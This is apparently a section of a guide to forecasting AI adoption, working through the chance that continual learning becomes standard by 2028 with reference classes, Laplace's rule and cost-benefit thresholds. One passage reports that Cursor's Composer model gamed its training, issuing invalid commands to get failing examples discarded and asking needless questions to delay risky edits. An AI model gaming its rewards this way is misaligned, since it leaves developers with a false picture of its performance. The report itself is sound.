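The evidence that the incumbent kept improving is only partly independent. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements to the Transformer, but no experiment has tracked a rival as it lost a real lead. The other two causes are the most vulnerable to the objection. Apart from the finding about mathematical ideas, the evidence for simpler methods consists of a few anecdotes, and the main one relies on DeepSeek's own explanation of what it dropped. The evidence for value unrelated to performance consists of similar accounts from companies, which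 have an interest in how people see their choices.

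## Judging a claim that a new method will become standard

A forecaster can estimate the probability that a new method will become standard, although warning signs alone can't identify the next failure. The six steps are to write a claim that a judge can settle, choose a reference class of similar cases, take a starting probability from its record, adjust for evidence about the new method, spread the probability over the years, and name the observations that would change it.

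The worked example is the forecast that continual learning will be standard by the end of 2028. Continual learning here means updating a deployed model's parameters (weights) from its experience. Developers normally freeze the parameters at release. As *Teaching AI to learn*, by the news site Transformer, explains, a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up saved text, and nothing the user tells it changes the model.

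### Write a claim that a judge can settle

Experts have made several dated forecasts about continual learning. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel offered an even bet on 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo replied with an earlier date, in an exchange that *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then to speed up the remaining research. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* adds a market price. (LMArena ranks models by users' votes.)

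| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | 50% by 2032 that AI learns on the job as well as a person |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | 50% by the end of 2028 for the same |
| By January 2026 | Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| December 2025 | Patel | Developers will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, but the human-level kind may take 5 to 10 more years |
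| May 2026 | Manifold traders | 57% that at least one top-ten model learns through its parameters before 2028 |

None of these is a forecast that most leading developers will use the method. Patel and Kokotajlo forecast a level of ability, which one company could reach alone. Douglas's forecast has less than a month left and seems to have missed, but people could still argue about what counts as "satisfying". Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* is also open to argument, because it requires the breakthrough to be widely accepted "as legitimate".

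The main choice in writing the claim is whether an update shared by all users counts, or only one that adapts the model to a particular person or company. Shared updates fit the literal definition, and some developers already make them. Personal updates are closer to what Patel wants, an assistant that knows its employer after six months. The version below counts both:

> By 31 December 2028, at least four of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI will offer the public a main model whose parameters they update at least once a week based on customers' use of it. The changes must outlast the session that produced them. Small sets of added parameters count, but stored text does not.

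Without the weekly minimum, any company that trained next year's model on this year's conversations would qualify. People often leave out such details because everyone seems to know what "continual learning" means, and the forecast then counts as correct as soon as a company uses the term as a product name.

### Choose a reference class

A narrow reference class, such as methods for updating models after release, contains cases very similar to the new one but too few to estimate a base rate, while a broad one, such as all new software, contains many cases that have little bearing on AI training. As a compromise, the list below contains ten proposals since 2017 for training advanced AI models. It is illustrative, because another forecaster would choose a somewhat different ten.

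| Method | Published | Shown to be standard? | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 | Yes, by about 2024 | 7 |
| Debate | 2018 | No | 8 |
| Amplification | 2018 | No | 8 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 2018 | No | 8 |
| Step-level rewards | 2022 | No | 4 |
| FP8 | 2022 | No | 4 |
| DPO | 2023 | No | 3 |
| Muon | 2024 | No | 2 |
| Coconut | 2024 | No | 2 |
| RLVR | January 2025 | Yes, by the end of 2025 | 1 |
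| Total | | 2 | 47 |

The list probably contains too many successes, because people remember successful methods better than failed ones. But some of the methods marked "no" may be in standard use without public disclosure, which would bias the list the other way.

Writing down the whole list of cases before calculating anything makes it harder to rely on whichever one comes to mind first. An enthusiast for continual learning will think of RLVR, which spread in a year, while a sceptic will think of debate, which still has not spread after eight.

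### Turn the record into a starting probability

When there are few past cases, the share that succeeded can be an absurd estimate of a new claim's chance of coming true. None of the three settled bets on change made between 1995 and 2014 came true on time, but that does not justify giving the next one a probability of zero.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is:

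(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the ordinary share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. For the three bets it gives 1/5, or 20%. With hundreds of cases the correction hardly changes the result, and the ordinary share is simpler.

The rule is easy to abuse when there are no past cases, because it then gives a probability of 50%, which is far too high for most new ideas. Someone could get that starting estimate just by calling a method unprecedented. Using a broader reference class avoids this problem.

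The ten methods have waited for different lengths of time, so each year of waiting can count as one case. With two successes in 47 years of waiting, the rule gives a yearly chance *h* of 3/49, or 6.1%.

To get from one year to several, assume that the chance is the same every year. The method fails to become standard in any one year with probability 1 − *h*, and in *t* years running with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. The chance that it becomes standard within *t* years is therefore:

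1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

For the two years to the end of 2028, this is 1 − 0.939² = 12%.

That figure is uncertain. It rises to 16% if DPO counts as standard since 2025 because Raschka called it mainstream. The years are also not independent, since whatever kept developers from using debate in 2021 probably still applied in 2022.

### Adjust for evidence about the method

Some forecasters make this adjustment by intuition so they can consider everything at once. Others multiply the odds by a number for each piece of evidence, which lets readers see and dispute every step. That number is how many times more likely the evidence is if the method will become standard than if it won't. A probability of 12% is odds of 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136.

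The best evidence for continual learning comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept, according to Cursor. The company has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

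1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current model.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters.
4. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become worse.

In a comparison of versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit its training setup. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked unnecessary questions, which delayed risky edits. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards.

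This puts continual learning in a released product, although the gains are small and come from the company's own test. Programming also gives a much clearer signal than most uses, such as advice about a marriage, because users either keep the code or delete it.

The first evidence against adoption of continual learning is that networks forget. New training overwrites what they learned before, a problem researchers first observed more than 35 years ago. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but he co-founded a company to build continual-learning systems. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that one celebrated Google design was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

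Learning from one customer is harder still. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that every online learning system shipped so far has learned the same thing across huge numbers of users, because changing parameters takes far more examples than a single session contains. One proposed remedy is to have a model work through a long session, then train a copy that hasn't seen the session to make the same predictions. The copy gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one reward for a week's work.

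Developers may also find that text in a model's context, which it can draw on while working, is enough. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called continual learning as Patel presents it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and expected better management of context. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar forecast for 2026 and 2027, based on models getting better at using their own notes. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner play once and leave notes for the next. Mowshowitz replied that longer context, better tools and well-chosen examples would fix many of Patel's complaints.

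The text route's weak point is how much memory it needs. By Patel's figures, Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of context, or about 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. Researchers have found ways to reduce this, and six months of work may eventually fit in the context. A simpler method that achieves most of the same result is a warning sign for a new one, as it was for step-level rewards.

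Developers also have reasons to want fixed parameters. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for testing and aligning models assume that the model stays the same. A company that updates a model every day would have to repeat its safety tests or accept that the old results no longer describe the product. Personal versions also use computing power less efficiently than a model with shared updates. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that chips run one set of parameters efficiently only when they generate thousands of texts at once, so a private copy for one person could waste over 99% of the computing power.

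*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that no frontier model learns by updating its parameters after release. In December 2026, there was still no public evidence that any of the six developers had such a model.

This example uses illustrative factors of 1.5 for Cursor's working product and 0.6 for the obstacles. The odds become 0.136 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, or a probability of 11%. Patel's essays, Lambert's reply and the Manifold price all draw on much the same public information, so giving each its own factor would count the same facts more than once.

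### Whether AI-assisted research shortens the lag

Most of the 47 years in the reference class passed before AI systems did much research. The largest disagreement in the example is about whether those years still apply.

People who would give the record less weight can cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and other evidence from late 2026. In *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, Linford (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's new code. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that AI may soon speed up its research enough to cross a threshold in the company's own policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

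The small number of leading developers could also make adoption quick, since four developers' decisions are enough to settle the claim. After one developer made progress with RLVR, the others worked out how from its product and soon copied it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects the same to happen once one developer makes some progress on continual learning.

One reason to trust the record despite the speed-up comes from John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because its weaker skills limit the overall gain. The estimate of a doubling also covers only Anthropic, while the claim depends on a fourth company adopting the method. FP8 and Muon also needed only four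 companies, and by December 2026 there was no public proof that either had reached that number.

Recent lags between publication and adoption also look shorter than they are, because any method published in 2024 or 2025 that is already standard must have spread fast, and slower ones haven't become standard yet. In the list above, one of the four methods published before 2022 became standard over a combined 31 years of waiting, compared with one of the six published since then over a combined 16 years. The second rate is about twice the first, but one success in each period is too few to show a trend.

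An older argument about OpenAI's o1 helps combine the two views. Patel noted in 2025 that getting from GPT-4 to o1 took about two years, though the idea seems simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz answered that most of that time was spent finding the idea and committing to it, and that building it took about four months once OpenAI knew it worked. AI could speed up the experiments without much speeding up a company's decision to commit, its safety tests or its negotiations with customers over their data.

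If research makes up a share *f* of the usual lag and now runs *k* times as fast, then *t* calendar years count as:

*t* / (*f*/*k* + 1 − *f*)

With *f* = ½ and *k* = 2, both illustrative, two years count as 2/0.75 = 2.67 years at the old pace, which raises the 11% to 14%. If research made up the whole lag, two years would count as four, and the 11% would rise to 20%. A forecaster who is sure that everything has changed should therefore have a clear reason for thinking that the non-research part has sped up too.

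Rounding 14% to 15% is reasonable because none of the inputs is precise to the nearest percentage point. This is the chance that developers will adopt the method, which is higher than the chance that a judge could confirm the adoption from public documents.

### Spread the probability over the years

The simplest way to spread the 14% over time is to assume the same chance each year, now about 7.3%. The cumulative chance is then 7% by the end of 2027, 14% by the end of 2028, 26% by the end of 2030 and 37% by the end of 2032. This assumption suits a forecaster who knows little about timing.

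The estimate for the first year is probably too high. Four companies would have to start and finish within twelve months, while RLVR took about fifteen months from the first preview of o1 to becoming standard. Lowering the estimate to 4% by the end of 2027 and keeping it at 14% by the end of 2028 fits that pace better. The estimates for later years may be too low if Patel is right to put even odds on human-level learning by 2032, since most developers would want it quickly once it existed.

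An easy mistake is to add the yearly chances together. At 7.3% a year, the sum passes 100% after 14 years, but the correct formula gives a 66% chance of adoption by then. Another is to think a method is more likely to be adopted soon because it is overdue. If the yearly chance is uncertain, each year without adoption is a reason to lower the estimate.

### Two other reference classes

Continual learning could also belong with methods that have already been used in a released language model. By early 2025, these included RLHF, DPO, FP8, RLVR and Muon. RLVR became standard within two years of its first release, and so did RLHF if it became standard by early 2024. Counting both as successes, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 43%.

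The estimate is lower if it is based on the ten rival optimisers that Kaiyue Wen and colleagues listed. None had demonstrably become standard by December 2026, so Laplace's rule of succession gives (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/12, or about 8%.

| Reference class | Record | Starting probability | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten proposals since 2017 | 2 in 47 years of waiting | 12% | 14% |
| Methods already in a released language model | 2 of 5 within two years | 43% | 39% |
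| Rivals to AdamW | 0 of 10 | 8% | 10% |

Each row uses the same adjustments, except that the factor of 1.5 for Cursor's product no longer applies. That product already puts continual learning in the second class.

The choice of reference class changes the answer more than any other illustrative input. The 39% is probably too high, because all five methods later reached a leading developer's main model and people remember them for that reason. Nobody has counted the methods that a small company released and the rest of the industry ignored. The 10% is probably too low, because developers can add continual learning to a finished model, as they did with RLVR, while a new optimiser has to replace one that works. An answer near 15% is sensible, but a forecaster should publish the range with it.

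### Name the observations that would change the number

Forecasters can wait to see what happens and then decide what it means, which keeps them open to surprises. Listing the important observations in advance is less flexible but stops them from explaining away bad news. For continual learning, the list might be:

- One of the six developers updates its main model every week from customers' use. This would raise the probability most.
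- Independent researchers show that a general model can learn from one customer's sessions for months without losing other skills. This would raise it moderately.
- Developers or regulators agree that safety tests apply only to fixed parameters. This would lower it.
- Businesses report that assistants with long context and saved notes learn their jobs well enough. This would lower it too.

An announcement that uses the words "continual learning" doesn't belong on the list. Patel expected one in 2026 even though he thought actual continual learning was years away, so such an announcement would be nearly as likely if the method weren't about to spread as if it were.

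The planned changes should also agree with the present number. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one of the six developers starts by the end of 2027. That is below Manifold's 57%, since Manifold also accepts models outside the six and learning that happens within a single session. If the probability would then rise to 33%, and otherwise fall to 3%, the average is:

0.40 × 33% + 0.60 × 3% = 15%

A forecaster whose average came to 25% would already have reason to raise the forecast.

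### Preparing for something that will probably not happen

At 15%, continual learning is much more likely to miss the deadline than to meet it. A planner may still want to prepare for it, because the decision also depends on how harmful it would be to prepare unnecessarily or to be caught unprepared.

Consider a safety team whose tests assume fixed parameters. It could build a system now that reruns the main tests on every new version of a model. The costs here are illustrative:

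- Building the system costs $0.2 million.
- If continual learning becomes standard and the team is unprepared, rushed work and missed faults cost $5 million.
- If it becomes standard and the team is prepared, the cost is $1 million.

Without preparation, the expected cost is 0.15 × $5 million = $0.75 million. With preparation, it is $0.2 million + 0.15 × $1 million = $0.35 million. The team should prepare, even though it will probably never need the system for this purpose.

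In general, preparing is worthwhile when the probability is greater than:

cost of preparing / (loss if unprepared − loss if prepared)

The threshold here is 0.2/4, or 5%. The probability is higher than that in all three reference classes, so the team can act without deciding which class is best. If the system cost $1 million, the threshold would be 25%, and the decision would depend on which reference class the team chose.

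If the team can build its system in three months, it could also wait until one of the six developers starts updating its main model, and pay for the system only then. If building takes two years and continual learning spreads as fast as RLVR did, starting then would be too late.
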